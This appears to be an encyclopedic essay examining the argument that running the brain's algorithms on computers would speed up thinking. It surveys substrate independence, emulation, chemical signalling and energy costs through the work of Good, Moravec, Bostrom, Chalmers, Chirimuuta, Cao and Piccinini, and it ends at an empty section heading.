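# The argument that thinking can be sped up by moving the brain's algorithms to computers

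## The argument and the ideas it rests on

For about sixty years, writers on artificial intelligence have argued that human thinking could run on a computer, and run much faster than it does in the brain. They reason that thought arises from the activity of nerve cells, which are far slower than computer chips. A fast nerve cell signals perhaps a few hundred times a second, while the switches on a modern chip can change state billions of times a second. If thinking consists of carrying out certain procedures, and a chip can carry out the same procedures, then a chip might get through a day of human thought in a few seconds. Proposed speed-ups range from a thousandfold to more than a millionfold.

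Programmers *port* a program when they make it work on a kind of machine it was not written for. A port of thinking is a new implementation, on different hardware, of a procedure the brain carries out. Philosophers call the physical material that carries out a procedure its *substrate*; living neurons are one substrate and silicon chips are another. The *speed-up* is the time a brain needs for a piece of thinking divided by the time the machine needs for it.

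### Five premises and a conclusion

The argument has five premises:

1. Thinking consists of procedures that the brain carries out.
2. These procedures do not need neurons. Some other material could carry them out.
3. People can obtain the procedures, either by understanding the brain or by copying it.
4. Computers can run the procedures once people have them.
5. Computers can run them far faster than the brain does.

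It follows that computers can do the brain's thinking far faster than the brain does it.

Premise 2 is the thesis of *substrate independence*, that different materials can carry out the same thinking. It concerns what is possible, so someone can accept it while doubting that anyone will ever extract the procedures from a living brain, as premise 3 requires. Premise 4 also doesn't imply premise 5. A computer that takes an hour to simulate one second of brain activity satisfies premise 4, but it is 3,600 times slower than the brain. A successful simulation is therefore weak evidence for the conclusion until someone measures its speed.

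People who use the argument usually also expect the faster thinker to get more done. That requires a further claim, often unstated, that running a mind faster yields more results. But if a chemist's mind ran a thousand times faster, a reaction that takes an hour would still take an hour, and the wait would feel like six weeks to the chemist.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. A neuron receives input on branching fibres called dendrites and keeps a small voltage across its outer membrane. When enough input arrives, the voltage crosses a threshold and the neuron fires a *spike*, an electrical pulse of about a millisecond that travels down a long fibre, the axon, to synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There the spike usually releases a chemical that makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength and change with experience.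 Most neuroscientists regard those changes in strength as a main physical basis of learning.

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was an early attempt to estimate when superhuman AI would arrive. It used round figures for the brain: a hundred billion neurons, 5,000 synapses on each, and 100 signals a second across each synapse. Bostrom thought most of these were more likely too high than too low, but they still show that the brain has a huge number of slow parts working at the same time.

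It is an open question how much of this activity a port would have to reproduce. The simplest model treats each neuron as either firing or not firing at a given moment, but in real neurons, whether a set of inputs triggers a spike can depend on their exact timing. Bostrom expected that a simulation with a time step of about a millisecond could handle nearly all such effects, and that simple standard units could replace neurons. He called the second expectation a good bet, which was a fair description in 1998.

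### One procedure on two kinds of hardware

An *algorithm* is a finite list of exact steps that leads from an input to an output. Each step is simple enough to follow without judgement. David Marr, a British neuroscientist, argued in *Vision* (1982) that a full account of any information-processing system must cover three levels. The first is what the system computes and why. The second is the procedure it uses, including how it represents the inputs and outputs. The third is the hardware that carries out the procedure.

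When a child adds 47 and 38, what gets computed is the sum, 85. Her procedure might be to add column by column, counting up. She starts at 7 and counts up eight places, keeping only the last digit each time: 8, 9, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. She writes down the 5. Because she passed from 9 to 0, she carries one, so the 4 in the tens column becomes a 5. She counts up three places from 5 and writes 8. The hardware is mainly her brain, along with a pencil.

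Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century calculator adds by the same procedure as the child, but with metal wheels. It has one wheel for each column, and each wheel has ten positions. To add 38 to 47, the operator sets the wheels to 47 and turns the units wheel eight notches, which takes it through the same digits as the child's count. As the wheel goes from 9 to 0, a mechanism moves the tens wheel forward by one. The operator then turns the tens wheel three notches, and the machine shows 85, the same sum the child got.

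The roboticist Hans Moravec also uses Pascal's machine as an example in his essay *Ripples and Puddles*. He says its cogwheels add better and faster than a human mind because they encode only the surface information that the calculation uses, and none of the millions of processes underneath in the brain. Pascal could leave out nearly everything a brain does only because he knew exactly what addition required.

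Two systems can get the same answers by different procedures. An adult who remembers that 7 and 8 make 15 doesn't need to count. Moravec notes that in long division, people use a sense of proportion to guess each digit of the quotient, while mechanical calculators subtract repeatedly. A port in the strict sense keeps Marr's upper two levels and changes only the hardware. A machine that matches the brain only in what it computes may be just as useful, but its speed is little guide to how fast the brain's own procedure would run on a computer.

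Moravec's best-known comparison between brain and computer falls on this boundary. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from his book *Mind Children* (1988), describes the retina, the sheet of neurons at the back of the eye. About 100 million light-sensitive cells feed layers of neurons that average the signals over large and small patches and pick out spots, lines and motion. A million output cells then send the results to the brain, each about ten times a second. Computer vision programs detect the same kinds of feature in television images, using at least 100 instructions per result. Moravec claims only that the programs perform approximately the same function. Programmers wrote them to work as detectors, and the comparison does not require them to follow the retina's own steps.

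### Rewriting, copying and training

Discussions of "putting the brain's algorithms on a computer" often merge three projects that need different things and would run at different speeds.

One way to move the brain's algorithms to computers is to work out what a piece of brain tissue computes and how, then write an efficient program to do the same thing, much as Pascal mechanized addition. Bostrom hoped to replace modules of 1,000 neurons in this way, using far less computing power than a simulation of every cell. But he noted that if researchers have to build a whole brain before they can build such modules, the savings will come only after human-level machines exist.

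Another project is to copy a brain without understanding how it thinks. The result is usually called an *emulation*, a model that reproduces a brain's outputs by reproducing its internal dynamics at a chosen level of detail, from simple spiking units down to molecules. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) imagined a robot surgeon making one from the brain of a conscious patient. The surgeon examines a clump of about 100 neurons, writes a program that simulates it, and connects the program to the surrounding tissue. The patient presses a button to switch between the clump and its simulation. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the clump and moves on to the next, until the whole mind is running on the computer.

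Nobody in this story needs a theory of thought, but the surgeon must know a great deal about neurons. In the 1989 version, Moravec adds that the surgeon relies on a comprehensive understanding of human neural architecture as well as on the scan. Copying therefore requires less understanding, but still some. Missing understanding also makes the copy run slower, because anyone who cannot tell which details matter has to keep them all, and each one takes computing time.

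The remaining project is to train a machine that owes little to the brain. Engineers build a system that can learn, expose it to data or an environment, and keep what it learns. Large language models are an example. They share with the brain the general idea of a network of simple connected units, but no one obtained their procedures by examining neurons. A model that wrote an essay in ten seconds would be good evidence that machines can do some intellectual work quickly, but it wouldn't show how long a computer running the algorithms of a human writer's brain would take.

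Some proposals fall in between, such as Bostrom's 1998 plan. He proposed finding the brain's learning rules, which he thought might number as few as two or three, giving a network a suitable starting structure, and letting it learn from cameras, microphones and robot limbs. The machine would learn the way the brain does but develop its own procedures. Bostrom noted that the plan could fail if each mental ability depends on its own intricate inborn wiring, because the starting structure would then be hopelessly hard to supply.

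### The argument from 1965 to 2025

The British statistician I. J. Good was the first well-known person to compare the speeds of computers and brains. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he expected computers to reach a billion pulses a second, perhaps a million times the brain's rate, but he drew a cautious lesson from the comparison. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. He argued that such a machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry and to learn much as a child does, through positive and negative reinforcement.

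Good thought the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", like the human cortex, which by his count has about five billion neurons that can all work in parallel. A single processor that handled one neuron per pulse would need five billion pulses to go once around the cortex. Even with a pulse rate a million times higher than the brain's, it would take 5,000 times as long. Good therefore did not conclude that a machine would think a million times faster. But he also pointed out that neurons are unreliable and the brain spends effort on redundancy, so a machine with reliable parts might need far fewer operations. It is still unresolved which consideration matters more.

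Moravec presents the speed-up as something a person might enjoy. Once the surgeon has finished, the patient finds a control labelled "speed". It was set to "slow" to keep the simulation in step with the remaining brain tissue. The patient turns it to "fast" and thinks a thousand times faster. Moravec writes that, while a dropped object falls, the patient would have time to consider whether to catch it and perhaps to solve its equations of motion. He worries about boredom, and suggests that a fast mind would have to edit its own program to delay it.

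Moravec does not derive the factor of a thousand in either text. The speed control also assumes a computer with plenty of spare capacity, since a machine just powerful enough to keep pace with the brain could not run the simulation any faster. Some of that capacity might come from a step he mentions in passing in the 1978 essay, where the surgeon merges several clump simulations into one equivalent but more efficient program. But merging them means rewriting them, which requires the understanding that copying was meant to make unnecessary.

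Speed had only a minor role in Bostrom's 1998 paper, which focused on when computers would match the brain's processing power and when neuroscience would supply the software. Bostrom defined a superintelligence by quality, as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He did refer to speed when he denied that the scientific community is a superintelligence, partly because nobody can hold a real-time conversation with it.

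The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the speed comparison to readers interested in catastrophic risk in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008). He argues that physics permits a brain that computes a million times faster than a human one. In the 2006 draft, he describes a map of all possible minds on which humanity fills a tiny circle, and warns readers against predicting an AI's behaviour by imagining themselves in its place. Picturing advanced AI as a sped-up person is an example of that mistake, unless the AI really is a port of the brain's algorithms.

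The term most people now use, *speed superintelligence*, comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which distinguishes several forms that superintelligence could take. Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum entry, *Speed superintelligence*, summarises it as one that can do what a typical human mind can do, only much faster. The definition doesn't depend on how the superintelligence was made, so an emulated person would qualify, as would a trained system with the full range of human abilities.

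Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the most recent popular version of the comparison in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that even if the work of one spike took 1,000 transistor operations, existing hardware could support thinking 10,000 times faster than a human's. Their online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, narrows the claim. The 1,000 sequential operations stand for the information a spike carries. They do not cover the work of deciding whether to fire, although Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if that needed many more sequential steps. The supplement uses the figure to show how quickly the abstract work of human-style thinking could go in principle, not to forecast the computation needed to fully simulate a neuron. It assumes people have already worked out how to make computers do the right computations, so the comparison is an argument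 for premise 5 that takes premise 3 as achieved.

### Chalmers's emulation argument

For the earlier premises, the clearest reasoning comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, examines Good's intelligence explosion step by step. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The emulation argument supports only the claim that there will be AI:

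- (i) The human brain is a machine.
- (ii) Before long, people will be able to emulate this machine.
- (iii) An emulation of it would be AI.
- (iv) So there will be AI before long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a ban.

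Chalmers supports (i) by arguing that every organ of the body appears to be a complex system of parts that interact according to laws, and he sees no reason to exempt the brain. For (ii), he argues that a simulation can approximate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, and that a close enough approximation will emulate any machine. He adds that science keeps getting better at understanding and simulating biological systems, with no limit in sight. Premise (iii) is close to true by definition, because an emulation reproduces approximate patterns of human behaviour and Chalmers stipulates that behaviour is the measure of intelligence for this argument. The stipulation lets him postpone the objection that a simulated brain might lack understanding or consciousness.

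If the argument works, it still doesn't show that moving the brain's algorithms to computers would speed up thinking. A machine in Chalmers's sense need not follow an algorithm, and he says that an AI need not be a computational system at all. If the brain relies on some physical process that no program captures, engineers might still build a device that uses the same process. That would be compatible with (iv) but not with Premise 4, and the switching speed of transistors would be irrelevant.

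The support for (ii) has a more serious problem. Simulating the microphysics is the most reliable way to emulate a brain, because it requires no insight into how brains work. But it is also the slowest way, and on any existing computer, a brain simulated molecule by molecule would run enormously slower than the original. To get a speed-up, the builder has to discard detail, and the argument from physics doesn't establish how much can be discarded.

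Chalmers also makes an argument that does not depend on emulation. He argues that evolution produced human-level intelligence without any foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to produce it too. This argument favours training or artificial evolution over copying the brain, and it does not require moving the brain's algorithms to computers. He doubts that emulation alone leads beyond human-level intelligence, because past a certain point a better emulation is only a more faithful copy. But running emulated brains on faster hardware might speed up the search for another method.

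Chalmers also stipulates that speed and intelligence are conceptually independent, so an increase in speed with no other relevant change does not count as an increase in intelligence. He therefore treats the "speed explosion", in which ever-faster machines design faster machines, as logically separate from Good's intelligence explosion. By his definition, an emulation of an average person running at a million times normal speed would be AI but not AI+, whereas Bostrom's 2014 scheme counts it as a superintelligence. Much of this difference is a choice of words, but there is some tension between Chalmers's stipulation about speed and his stipulation that behaviour is the measure of intelligence. On any task with a deadline, the faster of two otherwise identical minds will produce answers that the slower one cannot produce in time, so their behaviour will differ.

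## Whether thinking depends on the material of the brain

Pascal's calculator shows that metal wheels can do one kind of mental work. Premise 2, substrate independence, extends this to thinking in general. Philosophers have debated the premise since the 1960s, mostly asking whether it is possible in principle. Anyone who wants to speed up thinking by moving it to computers also needs to know whether a machine made of another material could do the brain's work affordably.

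### Why the material might not matter

In the 1950s, some philosophers proposed that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, so that pain is a certain kind of activity in nerve cells. Hilary Putnam objected in 1967 that too many different animals seem to feel pain. His examples included humans, other mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and octopuses, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*. If pain is one physical state, all these animals must be in that state exactly when they are in pain. Putnam thought it much more likely that different physical states play the same part in different creatures. Philosophers use the term *multiple realizability* for the idea that physically different systems can have the same kind of mental state.

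Putnam's account of what those states have in common became known as *functionalism*. Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it, how it affects other mental states, and what behaviour it leads to. Williams writes in *Two senses of medium independence* that Putnam first described minds as simple machines with a finite number of states. A coin-operated turnstile is such a machine. In its first state, a push does nothing and a coin switches it to the second. In the second, a push lets one person through and switches it back. Anyone can call the first state "locked" without knowing whether the parts are steel, plastic or electronic.

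The description of the turnstile also leaves out how long each change takes, and a turnstile that works ten times faster is still a turnstile. But Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, points out that many mental states do their job only if responses come at the right speed relative to the surroundings. A port running a thousand times faster than a brain would keep those relations only if its surroundings, real or simulated, sped up too. This matters much more for catching a ball than for proving a theorem.

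Putnam's examples are also limited because all the animals on his list think with neurons. Octopus and human neurons are arranged very differently, but both are living cells that signal with electrical pulses and chemicals. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the arrangement can vary, but much weaker evidence that the material can. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists several recent critics who doubt that multiple realizability is as widespread as philosophers assumed. Two of them, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale, argue that the examples combine broad descriptions of mental states with detailed descriptions of brains. If "pain" is broad enough to cover both a human and an octopus, an equally broad description of their brains will also cover both.

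In a different argument, familiar from Moravec's robot surgeon, silicon parts gradually replace the brain's neurons. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes a version in which tiny robots each learn to simulate one neuron and then take its place. If each new part responds to its neighbours exactly as the old one did, the person's behaviour stays the same even after every neuron has been replaced.

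The thought experiment shows what would follow if people had perfect substitutes for the parts of the brain, but it gives no reason to believe that they could make one. Chalmers accepts that it is a substantive claim to say such substitutes are possible, and that a computer could not supply them if a neuron's behaviour turned out not to be computable. He also says that they must replace anything else in the brain that matters, whether it is smaller than a neuron or outside the neurons.

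Defenders of premise 2 can return to Chalmers's claim that a simulation of the brain's physics can make its errors as small as anyone likes by using shorter time steps and more decimal places. If the brain obeys computable physical laws, this is a strong argument that some computer could reproduce what the brain does.

A computer that simulates a brain down to its proteins might be impossible to build. Cao notes that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond already takes a massive amount of computing. Simulating a whole brain this way could take more computing than is possible in the time and space available.

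### Lucas, Penrose, Dreyfus and Searle

Chalmers sorts the traditional objections by which step of his emulation argument they attack. For questions about speed, it is more useful to sort them by what they rule out. Some, if correct, would mean that a computer could not reach the answers a person reaches. Others grant that it could reach all the right answers and deny only that it would understand or experience anything.

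The philosopher J. R. Lucas used a theorem by Kurt Gödel to argue in 1961 that no machine can match the human mind. Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough to include arithmetic leaves some true statement of arithmetic unprovable. Lucas held that a human mathematician can still see that the statement is true. If he is right, computers lack some mathematical ability, not just conscious experience. But the mathematician can see that the statement is true only by knowing that the rules are consistent, and people have no general way to know that about a complicated system. Even if Lucas is right, a computer could still do most useful mathematics quickly.

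In 1994, the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose proposed that human thought depends on quantum processes in the brain that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could build devices that use the same processes. This defends the possibility of artificial intelligence, but not the argument about speed, which relies on transistors. If Penrose were right, his objection would damage that argument more than the other three do. However, nobody has shown that neurons use a process that no algorithm can reproduce, and Chalmers rejects the reasoning that led Penrose to expect one.

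The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1972 that human skill does not consist in following explicit rules for handling symbols. Chalmers points out that skill could still come from other kinds of mechanical processes, such as those in networks of simple connected units. Ordinary computers routinely simulate such networks. Dreyfus's objection therefore applies to writing down a thinker's rules by hand, but not to copying a brain or training a network.

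Massimo Pigliucci, another philosopher, offered a more practical argument in an article for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, after hearing Chalmers speak. He wrote that computers already had far more power and speed than human minds but were nowhere near intelligent, so human intelligence might not be algorithmic. His observation was fair for the machines of the time, but trained AI systems have since made it obsolete.

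John Searle objected in 1980 that a computer running a program understands nothing. He imagined himself in a room, answering written questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. His answers would be as good as a native speaker's, but he would understand no Chinese. Ned Block described a machine that holds sensible conversations by looking up stored replies. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, which sets both cases aside. He argues separately that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would share the important inner aspects of its mind. The dispute hardly matters for problem-solving, because both thought experiments assume that the answers are right, and a chemist could use a correct synthesis route whether or not the system that produced it understood chemistry.

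Chalmers thinks the most important remaining objection is that something nonphysical influences what the brain does. If so, a simulation of the brain's physics might produce the wrong behaviour, in which case the brain's algorithms could not be moved to a computer this way. He sees little evidence for this view but does not consider the matter entirely settled.

Whether a port would be conscious is a separate question, and it matters to anybody who hopes to become one. Biological theorists think that only living systems can be conscious, while functionalists think that the right organisation is enough. Chalmers supports the functionalists by considering what would happen to consciousness if a brain were replaced neuron by neuron. It might vanish with the loss of one tiny part, fade while the person noticed nothing and behaved as usual, or remain throughout, and he finds the last by far the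 most plausible. Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* challenges the assumption that computation is sufficient for consciousness. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 people with relevant expertise. Their median estimate was a 90% chance that computer systems with subjective experience are possible in principle, and they considered brain simulations the most likely kind to have it. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who take the idea seriously. Whether a port is conscious would affect the speed of problem-solving only if experience contributes something to human thinking that no computation can.

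### Two meanings of medium independence

Philosophers of computing usually discuss premise 2 under the name *medium independence*. The term comes from John Haugeland's *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985), which applied it to formal systems, such as chess, in which tokens move according to rules. Williams retells Haugeland's example of a chess game played with 32 radio-controlled helicopters on 64 rooftops. It is still chess, because only the positions and the rules matter. Billiards is not medium independent, because the size of the table and the texture of the cloth affect every shot. Haugeland suggested that brain cells and electronic circuits might, at some level of description, be two media for equivalent systems.

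Gualtiero Piccinini, who has developed one of the main current theories of physical computation, starts instead from a physical mechanism and leaves out details. For him, a process is medium-independent if its rules mention only differences between states, whatever physical property carries those differences. This is a stricter condition than multiple realizability. People can build mousetraps in many ways, but every mousetrap has to act on a mouse, whereas a computation doesn't have to act on any particular material. *The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* (2026), a conference abstract, repeats Piccinini's contrast between computation and digestion, which requires specific chemical changes to specific substances. Piccinini groups the brain's work with computation because, he argues, the important features of spikes are their rate and timing, which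 are similar whether the signal comes from the eye, the ear or the skin, and which a silicon circuit could also produce.

Williams argues that Haugeland is describing an abstract mathematical object, while Piccinini is describing a real mechanism with some details left out. This difference is central to Chirimuuta's criticism of premise 2. A description can leave out something essential, as a railway timetable leaves out engines. The formal description of a digital computer captures everything the computer is supposed to do because engineers designed it to carry out a formal system, but nobody designed the brain that way. Chirimuuta points out in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026) that neuroscientists leave details out of their models for convenience, and that a model's partial success does not show that the brain is running a formal system.

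Some philosophers go further and deny that computation is always medium-independent. Maley's *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation* criticises Piccinini's theory, and Williams describes a counterexample from Maley's other work. The differential analyser, a mechanical computer for solving equations, represents quantities by the actual rotation and displacement of its parts, so a description that left out their sizes and shapes would leave out the computation. Chirimuuta notes, however, that replacing a metal disc in such a machine with a rigid plastic one would not change what it does. A machine that depends on its physical form in Maley's sense may therefore still be easy to rebuild in another material, which is what matters for moving the brain's algorithms to computers.

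### Chirimuuta's practical test

Chirimuuta therefore proposes a stricter standard. What a system does is *practically medium-independent* only if it meets two conditions:

1. There is a formal description of the system that people could feasibly run in a fundamentally different material.
2. The description is rich enough to account for all the functional capacities that researchers have found in the system.

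Chirimuuta counts materials as fundamentally different when they differ in the way silicon and living cells do. She uses "feasibly" to mean within the laws of nature and a reasonable estimate of the resources available to people, without relying on unrealistic future technology. This rules out cases that are possible only in principle, such as running Microsoft Word on one of Charles Babbage's mechanical computers, because nobody could build one big and fast enough. She considers only the brain's cognitive capacities, so a port does not have to repair cell membranes.

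Present-day digital computers pass the test, according to Chirimuuta. Engineers could build slower and less efficient ones from other chemicals, and the software would do the same things. For the brain, the two conditions conflict. A network of simple artificial neurons is feasible to run but reproduces only some of what brains do. A description of every molecule might account for everything, but no one could run it. Moving the brain's algorithms to a computer requires a description between these two that is detailed enough but still feasible to run. Chirimuuta doubts that there is one, largely for chemical reasons.

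### Chemical signals

Cao argues that neuroscience has moved beyond the simple picture in which neurons exchange spikes and everything else in the brain keeps them alive. Neurons also release substances that spread beyond the synapse. One of them, nitric oxide, is a gas that passes through cell membranes, so it can reach cells that have no synapse with the sender. Astrocytes, cells that do not fire spikes, help regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, including the startle response. Cells use the molecule ATP as fuel, but neurons and astrocytes also use it as a signal. Cao concludes that evolution has tangled the brain's information processing with its metabolism.

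These findings make the neuron-by-neuron replacement much harder. A substitute that handles only spikes would miss the chemical messages. A full substitute would also need to sense and release chemicals, and to change with experience as a neuron does. Cao adds that the neuron may not be the right unit to replace, since a single dendrite can produce local spikes that rarely affect the rest of the cell.

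*The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* argues this point against Piccinini. Neurotransmitters are the chemicals that neurons release at synapses, and nobody has ruled out that they help carry the brain's computations. If they do, then some of the brain's cognitive operations are not computations, or its computations do not fit existing mathematical theories, or some computations depend on their medium.

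A defender of porting could accept any of these and still reply that a simulated calculation yields a real answer. Simulated digestion feeds nobody, because the purpose of digestion is to change real food, but a program that can calculate what a neurotransmitter would have done to the next cell does not need the neurotransmitter. Chalmers similarly writes that a simulated rainstorm is not wet but a simulated computer is a computer. Whether porting is practical depends on how much computing the chemistry requires. A program could represent the amount of dopamine in a small region as one number that rises and falls, which takes little computation, or it could follow each molecule, which is infeasible. For most of the processes on Cao's list, researchers do not yet know how little detail would be enough.

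Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru propose a view they call *biological computationalism*. According to Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru’s Biological Computationalism*, they hold that the brain combines discrete events with continuous changes in a fluid medium, and that its processing at one scale cannot be separated from its processing at others. Research in Estonia (2026) explains that there are no clean interfaces between the scales, so a researcher cannot separate the algorithm from the physical process. If this is right, a modeller who summarises the molecules in a few numbers will lose something that affects the neurons. But Milinkovic and Aru's proposal is about what a system needs to be conscious. They would need further evidence to show that a model with separate levels must also fail at planning or arithmetic.

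### The resource argument

Chirimuuta also makes a more general argument, based on evolution. Neurons take a lot of energy to build and run, and animals had to find the food to supply it. Natural selection therefore favoured nervous systems that did a lot of signalling with little material and energy. She argues that the most efficient way to do that is to use as many of the material's physical properties as possible.

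She illustrates this with a person who signals by moving one arm. The arm conveys one bit if only "up" and "down" count, and three bits if the code uses eight angles that a viewer can tell apart. But the code based on angles depends on how arms move, so it would be hard to transfer to a candle or a shoe. The electronics researcher Rahul Sarpeshkar found a similar trade-off in 1998. Analogue circuits, which use the natural behaviour of their components to calculate, can need far less energy and far fewer parts than digital ones, but they are noisier.

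People can move the function of a practically medium-independent system to a new material because most properties of the old material made no difference to that function. Those properties did no signalling, and something had to keep them from interfering. Chirimuuta's *The case against medium independence* (2024) gives the example of a computer's cooling fans, which use power only to stop heat from disturbing the circuits. Chirimuuta concludes that evolution would not have produced anything so wasteful, and that the brain's functions must therefore depend heavily on the particular properties of living cells. She therefore considers human-like artificial general intelligence on digital hardware infeasible.

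This is a good reason to expect that brains use much of their chemistry, but it does not follow that a port must reproduce that chemistry in detail. A synapse releases thousands of transmitter molecules, but their effect on the next cell over a few milliseconds may amount to a rise and a decay that a program can calculate from a few numbers. A property can be very useful to the brain even if its effect takes little computation to reproduce. Chirimuuta's argument also requires that most of the important properties take a lot of computation, and the pressure on animals to save energy does not establish that.

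Noise also limits how far thinking can depend on the brain's material. Chirimuuta accepts that cells have to guard against electrical cross-talk and unwanted chemical reactions. A signal that survives such disturbances cannot depend on the exact position of every molecule. One such signal is the spike, a standard, all-or-nothing electrical pulse. Citing the neuroscientists Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin, she writes that most of the brain's signalling uses local chemistry, which takes little energy, and that spikes take more but carry precisely timed signals over long distances. Evolution therefore favoured a standard pulse for that job, despite the extra energy. Cao also quotes a 2018 review in which Chirimuuta observed that living systems keep functioning through constant disturbance, so the patterns that matter may not be apparent in the most fine-grained descriptions. If so, a computer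 version of the brain's algorithms might not have to reproduce the finest detail.

### Energy and the cost of a port

Chirimuuta builds on a 2022 argument by the philosopher Paul Thagard. He argues that real information processing depends on energy, and energy use depends on the material, so information processing depends on the material. He admits that the argument is not strictly deductive, and it relies heavily on the word "depends". A lorry's fuel consumption depends on its engine, but lorries with different engines can deliver the same load. Thagard shows convincingly that the material affects how much energy a computation uses. To show that silicon cannot do the brain's work, he would have to show that it would need more energy than anyone could supply.

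Thagard also doubts that neurons could be replaced one at a time, because chips are much larger than groups of neurons, work on different timescales and use a different source of energy. These are difficulties with implanting chips in a living brain. If the brain's algorithms run on a computer outside the skull, the hardware does not have to fit into living tissue or share its blood supply.

Chirimuuta quotes a 2025 review in which Sharna Jamadar and colleagues write that the brain runs on about 17 watts while a large computing cluster uses about 2 megawatts, "up to six orders of magnitude more power". Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, but 2 megawatts is about 118,000 times 17 watts, or roughly five orders of magnitude. On these figures, the quoted gap is too large by a factor of more than eight.

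Even the corrected ratio is little evidence of how much power a port would need, because the cluster is not running a brain and the two systems do different work. A port could need much less than 2 megawatts or vastly more, depending on its level of detail. Its builders also wouldn't have to limit it to the energy an animal can get by foraging. Chirimuuta says that the energy cost of running standard artificial networks with billions of simple units is beyond all but the richest technology companies, but by her own definition, something those companies can pay for is feasible.

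Her argument for infeasibility rests on the next step, adding the chemistry to a network of that size. She calls it a reasonable inference that this would make the model impossible to run, but she leaves it to future work to calculate how much computing is needed to model both the chemical and the electrical signals in a circuit. Without that figure, we can't tell whether the obstacle is a shortage of electricity today or a demand that no civilisation could meet.

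### Replies from Drayson and Piccinini

Zoe Drayson, a philosopher of cognitive science, thinks that critics who appeal to the brain's chemistry have misunderstood the claim of medium independence. According to Chirimuuta, Drayson accepts that the physical properties of neural tissue affect how the brain processes information. But Drayson defines computation as carrying out a formal system, which does not include any particular material, and so argues that a computation in neurons is as medium-independent as one in electronics. Chirimuuta replies that she understood the claim but rejects this definition. She sides with Maley on analogue computers, and thinks the brain is more like them than like digital ones.

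Piccinini and his co-author Neal Anderson give a similar reply. In their view, Chirimuuta has shown that the brain's way of implementing its computations depends on neurons, but every implementation, including a laptop's, depends on its material in this sense. They also reject the inference from evolution, because even if a process evolved in a particular material and fits it very well, another material may be able to carry out the same computation, perhaps with different efficiency. They point to *neuromorphic* chips, which imitate features of neurons in silicon and already perform some tasks, such as image recognition, much more efficiently than conventional parallel processors.

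These are good replies to the claim that computation in the brain is by nature tied to neurons. They are less helpful to someone planning to move the brain's algorithms to computers, because a computation can be medium-independent by definition and still take too many resources to run in any medium but one. Anderson and Piccinini also concede more than they need to. They agree with Chirimuuta that no sparse description captures everything relevant about the brain, although one can for a digital computer. They think digital computers can simulate neural computations only with fuller, specialised descriptions, and that reproducing those computations rather than simulating them requires neuromorphic chips.

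Marr's three levels of explanation separate a procedure from its hardware, but he also wrote, in a passage that Cao quotes, that some styles of algorithm suit some physical substrates better than others. A brain has roughly ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, while a conventional computer has about as many connections as logic gates. A procedure that relies on the brain's many connections can run on the computer, but it may lose some of its speed because the computer has to do in sequence what the brain does all at once.

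### A test in the visual cortex

To study how much biological detail a port needs, which philosophical argument cannot settle, modellers can remove detail and see what goes wrong. Arkhipov, Gouwens and colleagues (2018), in *Visual physiology of the layer 4 cortical circuit in silico*, did this with a model of layer 4 of the mouse primary visual cortex, the layer that receives most of the signals arriving from the eyes. The model had 45,000 neurons, compared with about 70,000 in the layer itself. The 10,000 neurons at the centre each had a realistic branching shape divided into 100 to 200 compartments, and ten kinds of electrical conductance in the cell body. The other 35,000 were much simpler units that surrounded the detailed neurons so that the outermost of these would not behave as if they were at the edge of the tissue.

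The team adjusted the strengths of the connections using only two half-second stimuli, a moving grating and a grey screen. Without further adjustments, they then tested the model on other gratings, natural images, film clips, flashes and moving bars, in about 3,600 simulations. The model reproduced many, but not all, of the observations from recordings in mice.

Arkhipov and colleagues replaced the detailed neurons with *point neurons*, which have no shape and just add up their inputs. These simplified networks showed the same qualitative trends as the detailed model but matched the experimental numbers less closely. A version with synaptic effects that unfolded over time did better than one with instantaneous effects, and came closer to the detailed model's rhythms. Much of the realistic behaviour depended on the pattern of connections, in particular on a rule that excitatory neurons with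 similar preferences connect to each other more often and more strongly.

The experiment gives some support to the hope that a port would need little computation. Drastically simplifying the cells did less harm than one might expect from the claim that evolution put every property to use. But even the detailed version contained little of Cao's chemistry. It represented the action of a synapse as the sum of two decaying curves, and its neurons were exact copies of just five models. The comparison therefore tests how much of a neuron's electrical detail matters, but provides little evidence about nitric oxide or astrocytes. The model also left out long-term changes in the synapses, because each simulation covered only a few seconds. It reproduced activity in one layer of the visual cortex, which is much less than reproducing what a mouse sees or learns.

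### How much of the brain useful thinking needs

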